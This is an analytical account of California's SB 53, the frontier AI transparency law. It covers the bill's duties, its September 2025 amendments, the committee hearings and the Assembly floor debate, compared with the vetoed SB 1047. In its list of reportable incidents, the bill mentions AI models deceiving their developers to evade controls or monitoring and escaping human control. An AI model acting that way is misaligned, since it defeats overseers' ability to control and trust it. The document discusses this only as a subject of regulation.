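# The California Assembly's Debate and Vote on SB 53, September 2025

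## What SB 53 requires and why the Assembly had to vote on it

On the night of 12 September 2025, the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state's legislature, passed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The official count was 59 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The bill requires companies that train AI models with the most computing power to publish information about those models and report serious incidents to the state, with additional requirements for the richest companies. It was written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco whose broader AI safety bill had failed the year before.

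### The SB 1047 veto and the working group

That earlier bill was SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized it in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have needed safety protocols before training began, including a way to shut the whole system down. They would have had to hire outside auditors and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and adjusted the bill's scope over time. Penalties would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offense.

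Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by singling out the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The bill also did not consider whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. Newsom wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis", or roughly, evidence about what AI systems can do and how their abilities are changing.

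The same day, Newsom named three people to help lead that work: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which released a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and published the final version on 17 June.

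*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles for lawmakers under the motto "trust but verify", but endorsed no bill. It started from how little outsiders know about AI developers, citing a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing the steps they take to reduce risk and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models once in use. It therefore favored public disclosure of safety practices and of testing before release, protection for whistleblowers, and legal protection for independent researchers who probe models for dangers. It also favored a system for reporting harmful incidents, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. The system would begin with a narrow list of harms and widen as officials learned from the reports.

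SB 53 turns much of this into law, but it does not legally protect independent researchers or require companies to hire outside evaluators.

### Which companies and which risks

The Assembly voted on the 5 September 2025 version of the bill, which followed a last round of amendments. LegiScan lists no later changes, so members voted on the same text that was enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Official summaries are less reliable. For example, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reprinted a statement in which Wiener's office said companies would report incidents to the Attorney General. In the final text, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency.

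The bill defines a *foundation model* as a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a *frontier model* if its training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, which would take a machine doing a billion billion operations a second a little over three years. Later fine-tuning and other material modifications count toward the total. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. It is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

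Both thresholds fit poorly with the working group's advice. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against generic tests of company size because a small firm can build an influential and risky model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as the example. They also advised against using training computation alone, since it is a poor predictor of both a model's risk and how widely people will use it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the warning about company size to argue against SB 53.

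The point is fair, but it proves less than they suggested. The same report acknowledged that a revenue test may suit a law meant to spare startups, and one of SB 53's declared aims is to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. The bill still covers frontier developers with low revenue, but gives them lighter duties. A dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is a harder case, because the bill doesn't cover it. The bill's only provision for this is a yearly review, first due by 1 January 2027, in which the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions. The Legislature would have to pass another law to change them.

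Most of the bill's duties turn on the term *catastrophic risk*. The definition has several parts, and a risk has to satisfy all of them:

- The risk is foreseeable and material, and it arises from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- That activity would contribute materially to a very large harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion.
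- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

The privacy committee's synopsis gave the human toll as "more than 50 deaths", but serious injuries count as well. The bill excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Many familiar complaints about AI, such as biased hiring software or a long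 run of small unconnected frauds, would not normally meet the definition, however much total harm they caused.

### What the companies must do

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a *transparency report* when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For a company below the revenue line, the report need only give the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A company can put all this in the technical description, or "system card", that many developers already publish with a model.

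Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police; that authority need not be OES. The bill recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
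- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can involve no actual harm. The theft of a model's weights does not trigger a report unless someone is hurt. This is in the spirit of the working group's advice to begin narrowly, but it means OES may not hear of some events that would interest it a good deal. Members of the public may also submit reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 OES must produce an annual summary that does not identify any company.

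The bill also places two duties on all frontier developers. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, though the bill excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. They also may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who warns the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The protected group is small because it includes only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, and other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

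The bill requires more of large frontier developers. Each must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only in-house. The company must review the plan every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. Its transparency reports must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved.

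The bill sets no minimum standard of safety for the plan. A company breaks the law if it falls short of what it promised, so a cautious one has some reason to keep its promises vague, and a company that promises little and keeps its word may well comply. Publication creates pressure in the other direction, since rivals, journalists and legislators can read the plan and compare it with others. A company can black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

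Large frontier developers must send OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries stay confidential. The developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, which face up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or departing from their own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Employees can bring whistleblower claims against any frontier developer, however, and may recover attorney's fees.

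The rest of the bill concerns CalCompute, a proposed public cluster of computers for research. The privacy committee explained that the cluster is needed because universities lack the computing power to study AI at the scale at which the big companies build it. SB 53 only sets up a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to report by 1 January 2027. The consortium provision takes effect only if the Legislature provides the money. In *What They Are Saying*, Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as creating the cluster itself.

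### One model, two companies

Suppose two companies each train the same model with 3 × 10^26 operations and offer it to the public. One had $100 million in revenue last year and the other had $5 billion. Both are frontier developers, but only the second is a "large frontier developer."

| | $100 million company | $5 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Not required | Must publish and follow one |
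| Transparency report | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts plus summaries of risk assessments |
| Critical safety incidents | 15 days to OES; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | The same |
| Risks from internal use | No summaries required | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; notice of rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
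| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Suppose a thief steals each company's model weights and a person is injured as a result. Both companies must report the incident to OES within 15 days. If neither does, both have broken the law, but the penalty clause applies only to the $5 billion company, whose maximum penalty for that violation would be $1 million, or 0.02% of its annual revenue. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first offense involving a model with $100 million in computing costs would have been $10 million. If the smaller company's revenue, alone or combined with a parent company's, passed $500 million in one calendar year, it would become a large frontier developer the next year, even if its model hadn't changed.

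### How a Senate bill becomes law

SB 53 could not become law without the Assembly's approval. The state constitution, as reproduced by Casemine, requires a majority of each house's full membership to support a bill in a recorded roll call. According to the California Budget & Policy Center, that means 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly and 21 in the 40-seat Senate, so being absent or not voting has the same effect as voting no. SB 53 began in the Senate, which passed an earlier version 37 to 0 on 28 May 2025. It then went to Assembly committees, which can amend a bill or keep it from reaching the floor. A bill that gets through committee comes to *third reading*, when the full house debates it and votes on passage. Because the Assembly had amended SB 53, the Senate had to vote again to accept the changes, a step called *concurrence*. If the Senate had refused, a conference committee of three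 members from each house would have had to agree on a common text. A bill that passes both houses goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

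## How the amended bill was brought to the floor

The bill that the Senate passed 37 to 0 on 28 May 2025 was much smaller than the one the Assembly voted on in September. It protected whistleblowers at AI companies and began planning for CalCompute. Wiener was waiting for the working group's report before adding more. He explained this to the Assembly's privacy committee on 16 July, in a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The unanimous Senate vote is therefore weak evidence of support for the final law.

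### July and August

The California Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025), part of the house's daily agenda, gives the date of each step. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 12 to 0 on 1 July. On 8 July, Wiener amended it to require published safety plans, transparency reports and incident reporting. So neither the Senate nor the Judiciary Committee had voted on these requirements, which now make up most of the act.

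The privacy committee was the first to do so, and it asked for changes of its own, which Bennett (2025) listed in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*. The bill would apply only to companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue, to spare startups. Developers would have 24 hours to report an imminent threat, and would have to disclose whether they could shut a model down. From 2030, they would also need a yearly outside audit of whether they were following their own safety plans. That date was chosen to give an auditing industry time to grow. Wiener accepted all of these changes.

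On 16 July, members complained mainly about the timetable. Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat who had not voted for SB 1047, said the committee had been given about a week to absorb the material, including a 53-page staff analysis. She voted aye but told Wiener to settle his differences with the opponents and make sure Newsom could support the result. Alexandra Macedo, a Republican who had voted for the bill in the Judiciary Committee, said she would not vote that day but looked forward to supporting it on the floor. The vote was 10 to 0, with five members not voting. The daily agenda gives 9 to 0, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's own record, *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025), lists ten ayes.

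The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills would cost the state. On 20 August the committee put SB 53 on its suspense file, a holding list for expensive bills, many of which go no further. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on the version it had seen, and the agency in charge of CalCompute's planning estimated that the planning would cost $2.5 million. On 29 August the committee voted 11 to 1 to release the bill with amendments. David Tangipa, a Republican, cast the only vote against it.

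### The deadline and the waivers

Little time was left, because 12 September was the last day scheduled for passing bills that year. The session runs for two years, so SB 53 could have come back in January, but Wiener had been telling colleagues that the matter was urgent.

The state constitution also requires a bill's final text to be in print and online for 72 hours before either house passes it, unless the governor declares an emergency. Any amendment restarts the 72 hours. On 4 September the presiding officer, Josh Lowenthal, told members that this rule was holding up more than half of the Senate bills before them, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2025). The last practical day to amend SB 53 and still vote on it on the 12th was therefore 9 September.

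The bill needed help from several procedural rules to get through that week:

- **Assembly Rule 69(b)(1)** sets the house's own deadline for handing in floor amendments. On 4 September Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry obtained unanimous consent to waive it for every bill until 5 p.m. the next day, the cutoff under the two houses' joint rules. The Assembly adopted the SB 53 amendments on 5 September.
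- **Assembly Rule 77.2** allows the presiding officer to send a bill back to committee after substantial floor amendments. Lowenthal used it on 8 September to return SB 53 to the privacy committee, as the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) records. He did not need a vote.
- **Joint Rule 62(a)** governs public notice of hearings. Another committee's rules, in the California Assembly's *Committee Rules* (2025), put the normal notice at four calendar days, or two if a different committee has already heard the bill. On 9 September Aguiar-Curry obtained unanimous consent to waive the rule so that the privacy committee could meet on the 11th.

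The daily agenda shows no suspension of Assembly Rule 63 for SB 53 through 11 September. It does show the Assembly suspending the rule in July for another bill, SB 274, whose committee report and second reading then fell on the same day.

A single member could have refused consent to the hearing waiver, but this would probably have delayed the bill by only a few minutes. When a Republican withheld consent on a different bill on 8 September, the majority carried the motion 54 to 20. The return to committee was a more serious risk. SB 53 needed eight votes from the committee's 15 members, and in July another bill had failed there with seven ayes and five noes. An amendment on 11 September would have pushed the floor vote past the deadline, so the committee could only pass the bill as it stood or stop it for the year.

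### What changed in September

The Appropriations amendments were printed on 2 September and the floor amendments on 5 September. Assembly staff wrote a floor analysis of each version, both titled *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Comparing the first analysis with the second, by Bennett, shows what the floor amendments changed.

| | 2 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers above both the computing threshold and $500 million in revenue | The same companies, plus lighter duties for frontier developers with less revenue |
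| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | OES |
| Who can change the bill's scope | Attorney General, by regulation | The Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Ability to shut down a model | Developers must disclose whether they have it | No such disclosure |

The first analysis called the bill's approach "light-touch" and the second "extremely light-touch". But two of the industry's larger gains came before the final round. The revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million by 2 September, and the outside audits had probably been dropped by then too, since the analysis of that version does not list them.

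In the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, written for the 11 September hearing, committee staff compared the new text with the version members had approved in July. The maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models used in-house, and would send confidential summaries to OES instead. In July the theft of a model's weights had counted as a reportable incident by itself, but now it counted only if someone was hurt. The bill also excused misstatements made reasonably and in good faith, and barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

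Wiener told the committee that he had worked on the amendments with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, also described negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Neither named the people involved or said who had asked for which change.

The industry gained more from the changes, which removed the audits, most of its financial exposure and the possibility that an Attorney General would widen the bill by regulation. The administration also gained, whether or not it had asked for them, because OES and the Department of Technology answer to the governor, while voters elect the Attorney General separately.

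The sponsors kept the core of the bill, the enforceable safety plans. They also won basic reports from frontier developers with less revenue and a yearly review of each large company's plan. Most importantly, they had a bill that Newsom was more likely to sign. But the amendments left outsiders with much less information for checking a company's claims about itself, because the bill no longer required audits and the internal-use assessments would not be public. This moved the bill away from the advice of the working group, which had stressed the value of independent evaluation.

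### The opponents' letter

After the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the trade group TechNet still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They explained their reasons in a joint letter, which the committee's staff quoted at length.

They complained about company size but overlooked the lighter duties that the 5 September text gave smaller frontier developers. They also wanted the bill to say that a developer is not responsible for a model after an unrelated company has substantially modified it. This request is reasonable because companies routinely adapt one another's models, and a developer that releases its weights openly has little control over what others do with them.

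The groups objected to sending OES a summary of internal risks every three months, warning that criminals or foreign governments might steal them. They quoted the working group's advice to be careful about disclosing specific vulnerabilities, but that advice was about public disclosure. The summaries were confidential, and OES must restrict them to staff who need them. Theft remains a concern because a state office that collects such documents becomes a target. The three-month interval is less rigid than the letter implied, because a company can set another reasonable schedule.

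The groups saw no need for a whistleblower law specific to one industry, and thought that terms such as "specific and substantial danger" were too subjective. The best answer came from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, who had said in July that existing law mainly protects people who report something illegal, and that much of the conduct that worries the bill's supporters is legal. The letter cited existing protections for reports of unsafe working conditions, but these would not obviously cover a danger to the public from a model.

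Their last objection was to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and for more flexibility in the 15-day limit on incident reports. The bill lets a company amend a report as it learns more, which partly meets the second request. It has no correction period, though penalties vary with severity.

The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, opposed the bill outright. In a letter that staff reprinted in both floor analyses, the group called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said that planning for speculative harms would take money away from innovation. It also objected to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". The September text had no such threshold, but SB 1047 had used that figure the year before.

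### The 11 September hearing

The privacy committee met during a recess of the floor session, with SB 53 as its only business. Each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each. CalMatters also published the transcript of this hearing, where the objections were aired in public for the last time.

Billen argued that many companies had already promised to test their models and be open about the results, and that SB 53 would be the first law to require them to do so. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, but its governor had not yet decided whether to sign it. That bill gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, spoke about CalCompute. She said Stanford had about 300 of the specialized chips needed to develop large models, while Microsoft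 had 1.8 million. Emily Pappas then registered support on behalf of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The opponents spoke briefly. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber thanked Wiener for his work and referred members to the letter. Representatives of TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress said they agreed with her. The questions came from two Republicans, Diane Dixon and Joe Patterson.

Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked how anyone could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that a disaster would harm innovation more, because the public would demand much harsher rules afterward. He added that the bill was mostly about disclosure and let companies protect trade secrets. His point about a disaster is a plausible argument for some regulation, but it does not show that SB 53 would prevent one.

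She then asked about the worst that could happen, and Wiener mentioned weapons of mass destruction and attacks on banks or the electric grid. He also brought up chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves, but conceded that the bill might not cover them. A single such death would fall far short of the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk.

Dixon then asked whether "nefarious" people would care about following the law at all. Wiener said that developers can design models to be harder to misuse, and that the bill covered the large labs known to be building the most powerful ones. He admitted that someone could always "go rogue". The bill doesn't require such designs, however. When Dixon pointed out that a dangerous developer might have less than $500 million in revenue, Wiener answered that the bill had to strike a balance, since startups have fewer resources. Bauer-Kahan added that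 bad actors would not identify themselves, but that whistleblowers inside a company might identify them. The bill protects only a small group of employees at frontier developers.

Dixon's last question was why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener said he could not speak for them and noted that they were not there. Neither mentioned that Anthropic's lobbyist had just spoken in favor of the bill. Still, Dixon had a point about the rest of the industry. The committee's list of supporters had 56 entries, including Encode under three different names, and Anthropic was the only leading AI developer on it. OpenAI, Google and Meta were not on that list or among the nine registered opponents. They had registered no position in their own names with this committee, but they may have taken one elsewhere or worked through trade groups. Daylami had told the committee in July that CalChamber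 represented both large and small businesses.

Anthropic had explained its support in a letter to the committee. It would rather have had federal rules but expected AI to advance before Washington could agree on them. It preferred SB 53's reliance on disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. The company said that it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices. The law would therefore require fairly little new work from Anthropic, which makes its endorsement less of a concession. Its better argument was that without a legal requirement, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with their rivals.

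Patterson asked how the law would apply to companies outside California, including any that did no business there. Wiener said that doing business in the state would trigger the law, so California companies would be at no disadvantage, and that as far as he knew all the relevant developers did business there. He had no answer for a developer that did not. He said he would prefer a single federal law, but that Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law and he was "not holding [his] breath".

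The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill 12 to 1. Its *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) for that day show Dixon and Irwin voting aye, and Patterson and Carl DeMaio, another Republican, not voting. Macedo cast the only no vote, though in July she had expected to support the bill on the floor, and most of the amendments since then had moved it in the direction its critics wanted. She did not speak at the hearing, so the transcript does not explain the change.

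## What was said in the floor debate

The Assembly took up SB 53 late on Friday, 12 September, the last scheduled day for passing bills. Clerks had given the bill its second reading, a formality, only that afternoon, so it was not yet on the third-reading agenda. Majority Leader Aguiar-Curry obtained unanimous consent to take it up "without reference to file", or out of agenda order, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025). An objection would have forced a vote on the motion. Heath Flora, a Republican, forced such a vote that day over two budget bills and lost, 45 to 17.

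The Journal does not record when the debate began. At 10:11 p.m. on 12 September, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan paused the vote on a bill about price-setting algorithms until absent members could come in. The Assembly then passed a gambling bill and turned to SB 53. The Journal's page headings change to 13 September three pages later, so the debate took place before midnight. Members were tired and joking. Josh Lowenthal, who was presiding, had just told them, "The faster we get to business, the faster we get out."

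The debate runs to about 600 words in CalMatters' transcript, or roughly four minutes of speech. It could not have led to changes in the bill, because any amendment would have restarted the 72-hour clock. Members could pass SB 53, reject it or leave it for another year, for example by moving it to the inactive file. Nobody tried to do that with SB 53, though Carl DeMaio had tried it with a different bill earlier in the day and lost, 13 to 45.

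### Bauer-Kahan's presentation

Bauer-Kahan was the bill's *floor manager*, the Assembly member who presents a senator's bill. She began by saying that AI scientists and companies had warned that advanced systems could give expert advice on designing weapons of mass destruction, and might soon act on their own in ways that endanger life and property. Many companies had promised to manage these risks, she said, but their adherence had been "patchy" and no legal requirements ensured that they acted responsibly.

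She gave no example of a broken promise. The working group's figures showed that companies disclosed little about how they reduce risk, not that they had broken commitments. Anthropic's letter suggested the opposite, describing the bill's requirements as things many leading developers already did. "Patchy" may well have been a fair description, but the debate did not establish that it was.

Her point about the law was too broad, because AI companies face ordinary liability for harm and California already required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. The bill's sponsors were more careful, calling advanced AI "currently mostly unregulated" in a letter reprinted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

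Bauer-Kahan then said that SB 53 dealt only with very large risks, involving more than $1 billion in damages or "more than 50 deaths or injuries in a single incident". Her description was closer to the bill than the Senate's analysis, which mentioned only deaths, but she left out that the injuries must be serious. These figures define catastrophic risk, and some duties in the bill apply to smaller harms. For example, a company must report a theft of model weights that injures one person.

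She added that these were "the very risks the report said there was growing evidence for", referring to the working group's report. The report's phrase, as the sponsors quoted it, was "unclear but growing evidence" of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Dropping "unclear" made the evidence sound firmer than the experts had judged it.

She listed "four simple things" that the bill would require of companies with revenue of $500 million or more. Two of them would also apply to companies with less revenue.

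| Duty as she described it | Who has it under the bill |
|---|---|
| Have and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers |
| Report on how they carry out the plan, for example by publishing safety test results | Large frontier developers; the rest publish only basic facts about a new model |
| Report serious incidents | All frontier developers |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers |

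She was probably simplifying. Wiener had explained to her committee the day before that companies below the revenue threshold would still have limited obligations, as CalMatters' transcript of that hearing shows. But a member who relied on her speech would have thought the bill placed no obligations on smaller developers. The trade groups had made much the same mistake in their letter opposing the bill.

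"This is what the report recommended," she said of the four duties. She was broadly right, because the report had favored something like each of them. But the report endorsed no bill, as the sponsors' letter acknowledged, and SB 53 departed from its advice on company size and independent evaluation.

Bauer-Kahan finished by calling the bill "heavily negotiated" and saying, correctly, that Anthropic and many AI governance groups supported it. She did not mention SB 1047, its veto, the fines in SB 53, or anything the September amendments had removed.

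### Ahrens on innovation and CalCompute

The only other speaker was Patrick Ahrens, a Democrat whose district includes the Silicon Valley city of Santa Clara. He spoke as co-chair of the Technology and Innovation Caucus. He said the worst thing legislators could do would be to stifle innovation. He twice called the bill "light touch", and said it had come through intense scrutiny by large technology companies, startups and academics. He too named Anthropic as a supporter.

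Ahrens also said that the bill would drive development forward "by providing [the state's innovators] access to resources through CalCompute". The bill only provides for planning the computing cluster, so no startup could use it until the state had funded and built it. Wiener had encouraged this misunderstanding the day before, when he told the privacy committee that the bill contained "an exciting new public cloud". He also said that more than one college campus had already asked to host it, which suggests real interest.

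He also overstated the bill's support when he spoke of "large companies like Anthropic", since no other leading AI developer had registered support with the committee. His description of the bill as "light touch" was better supported, because the bill set no minimum safety standard and its fines were small. Nobody asked whether such a light law does enough.

### The remark about OpenAI

When no one else wished to speak, Lowenthal invited Bauer-Kahan to close. She thanked Ahrens, joked that she did not know which city he came from, and said that "although OpenAI is opposed, their own model recommends an aye vote".

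It is unclear whether OpenAI opposed the bill. The Senate analysis does not include OpenAI among the eight opponents it lists as of 9 September, but this is weak evidence because the analysis also omits Anthropic from the supporters and the Chamber of Progress from the opponents. The privacy committee's fuller list did not include OpenAI either. When Diane Dixon asked at the 11 September hearing why the large platforms had taken no position, Bauer-Kahan, who was chairing, did not correct her.

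OpenAI had been lobbying on the subject, however. On 11 August, its chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom proposing that international and federal AI safety frameworks count toward compliance with state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI's post introducing the letter warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety" (OpenAI, 2025). *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the critic nomadsvagabonds, argued that the proposal directly targeted the core of bills like SB 53.

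That reading is plausible, since a company that could satisfy California by following other rules would have less to fear from the state's own. Still, asking the governor for another way to comply is different from asking the Assembly to reject a bill. OpenAI may have opposed SB 53 in private, and Bauer-Kahan may have known it, but the public evidence supports only the weaker claim that OpenAI wanted the state to defer to other rules. Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company was publicly supporting SB 53 and asking California to add to it.

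The second half of her remark is impossible to check because she did not say which model had recommended an aye vote, what someone had asked it or what information it had. A chatbot's answer can change with the wording of a question and does not represent the views of the company that made it. The joke worked well enough, and it let her mention a famous company's opposition without discussing the reasons for it.

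### The debate on SB 1047 a year earlier

The Assembly had debated SB 1047 on the afternoon of 28 August 2024. Steve Bennett, a Democrat from Ventura, presented it for Wiener, and four members spoke after him, all in favor. CalMatters' transcript of that day shows them relying much more than the 2025 speakers on the size of the danger and the failings of Congress:

- **Devon Mathis**, the only Republican to speak, said it was time for big technology companies to follow some rules. He worried about failures of the power grid and water systems.
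- **Jim Wood**, a Democrat, admitted that he knew very little about AI. He answered colleagues who had heard from lobbyists that the state should wait for Washington. California had acted against surprise medical bills, he said, and the federal government had taken five years to catch up.
- **Rick Chavez Zbur**, a Democrat, read from the bill's definition of critical harm, which included weapons causing mass casualties and damage above $500 million. He did not think California could wait for a dysfunctional Congress.
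- **Al Muratsuchi**, a Democrat, also said he did not fully understand AI, but he had noticed when one of its "godfathers" called it a possible threat to all of humanity. He had asked one of the bill's sponsors whether it would drive developers out of California, and decided that the state had to act anyway.

No opponent spoke then either, but Bennett answered the opponents' arguments in his closing speech. He called SB 1047 "a close bill." He responded to the charge that it would stifle innovation by saying that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on a model. He also rejected the charge of unreasonable liability, saying that developers could already face lawsuits and that the bill required only reasonable efforts. He denied that it would ban openly released models, since it covered a model only while the developer controlled it.

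He also responded to the argument that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying models. He said that murder is illegal, but gun manufacturers still have a responsibility to make guns safely. The analogy supports placing some duties on developers, but it doesn't settle the harder part of the dispute, which was how far those duties should go when a developer cannot foresee most uses of a general-purpose model.

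Bennett was less accurate about what SB 1047 required. He called it "the lightest touch you could possibly come up with" and said it only required companies to do their own due diligence. Its rules on shutdown, audits and release went well beyond that. Supporters described both of Wiener's bills as "light touch", though the term fits SB 53 far better.

The public dispute over the bill had been much more heated than the floor debate. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported fierce opposition from technology leaders, startups and investors. OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill the week before, arguing for federal rules. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor, also opposed it, so Democrats in the Assembly were under pressure from their own party. Anthropic gave the bill cautious support.

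Wood, who had returned to the chair, called for votes eight times, compared with the usual three that day, and closed the roll at 41 ayes and 9 noes. The bill needed 41 ayes. Ghaffary reported this count, but the Assembly's official Journal for that day lists 48 ayes and 16 noes. Nine Republicans and seven Democrats, including Jacqui Irwin, voted no. Two Republicans, Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted aye.

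### The appeal to wavering members

Bauer-Kahan and Ahrens did not explain why they chose their arguments, so their reasons can only be inferred. In 2024 a substantial number of Democrats had voted no or not voted. The speakers could reassure members who had worried then about harming the industry by pointing out that a leading AI company and the co-chair of the technology caucus supported the bill. They could also tell members who did not want to back another doomed bill that this one followed advice the governor himself had requested. Because they emphasized transparency, they did not have to persuade anyone that disaster was likely, since even a skeptic might agree that companies should publish their safety plans.

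Twelve of the members who voted no on SB 1047 were still in the Assembly in September 2025. The two Journals show that five of them voted for SB 53: Dixon, Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Kate Sanchez and Avelino Valencia. Two voted no again and five did not vote. The debate probably had little to do with the change. SB 53 was a milder bill, its supporters had spent months negotiating over it, and Dixon and Irwin had already voted for it in committee the day before.

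The opponents' silence is harder to explain. Tiredness alone does not account for it, because Alexandra Macedo and David Tangipa had both spoken against the bill on pricing algorithms minutes earlier, then voted against SB 53 without speaking. The difference in who was affected may have mattered. Farmers had organized against the pricing bill, and Macedo spoke for them at length, while SB 53 affected a handful of technology companies. The opponents may also have seen that SB 53 was going to pass. Because none of them spoke, supporters did not have to defend their claims, some of which were mistaken.

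### The transcript and the video

The Journal records motions and votes but not ordinary debate, so the most convenient source for these speeches is the transcript on Digital Democracy, CalMatters' website about the Legislature. The SB 53 passage comes late in a very long day, between SB 451, the gambling bill, and AB 531, a bill on geothermal energy.

The transcript has mistakes, such as "Eyes 13" for "Ayes 13" and "AB54" for AB 154 in other parts of the session. In the SB 53 debate, Bauer-Kahan is transcribed as saying that the bill would require rich companies "to have trained" powerful models. She almost certainly said "that have trained", to describe which companies the bill covers. Read literally, the transcript's wording would mean that the bill requires companies to train models.

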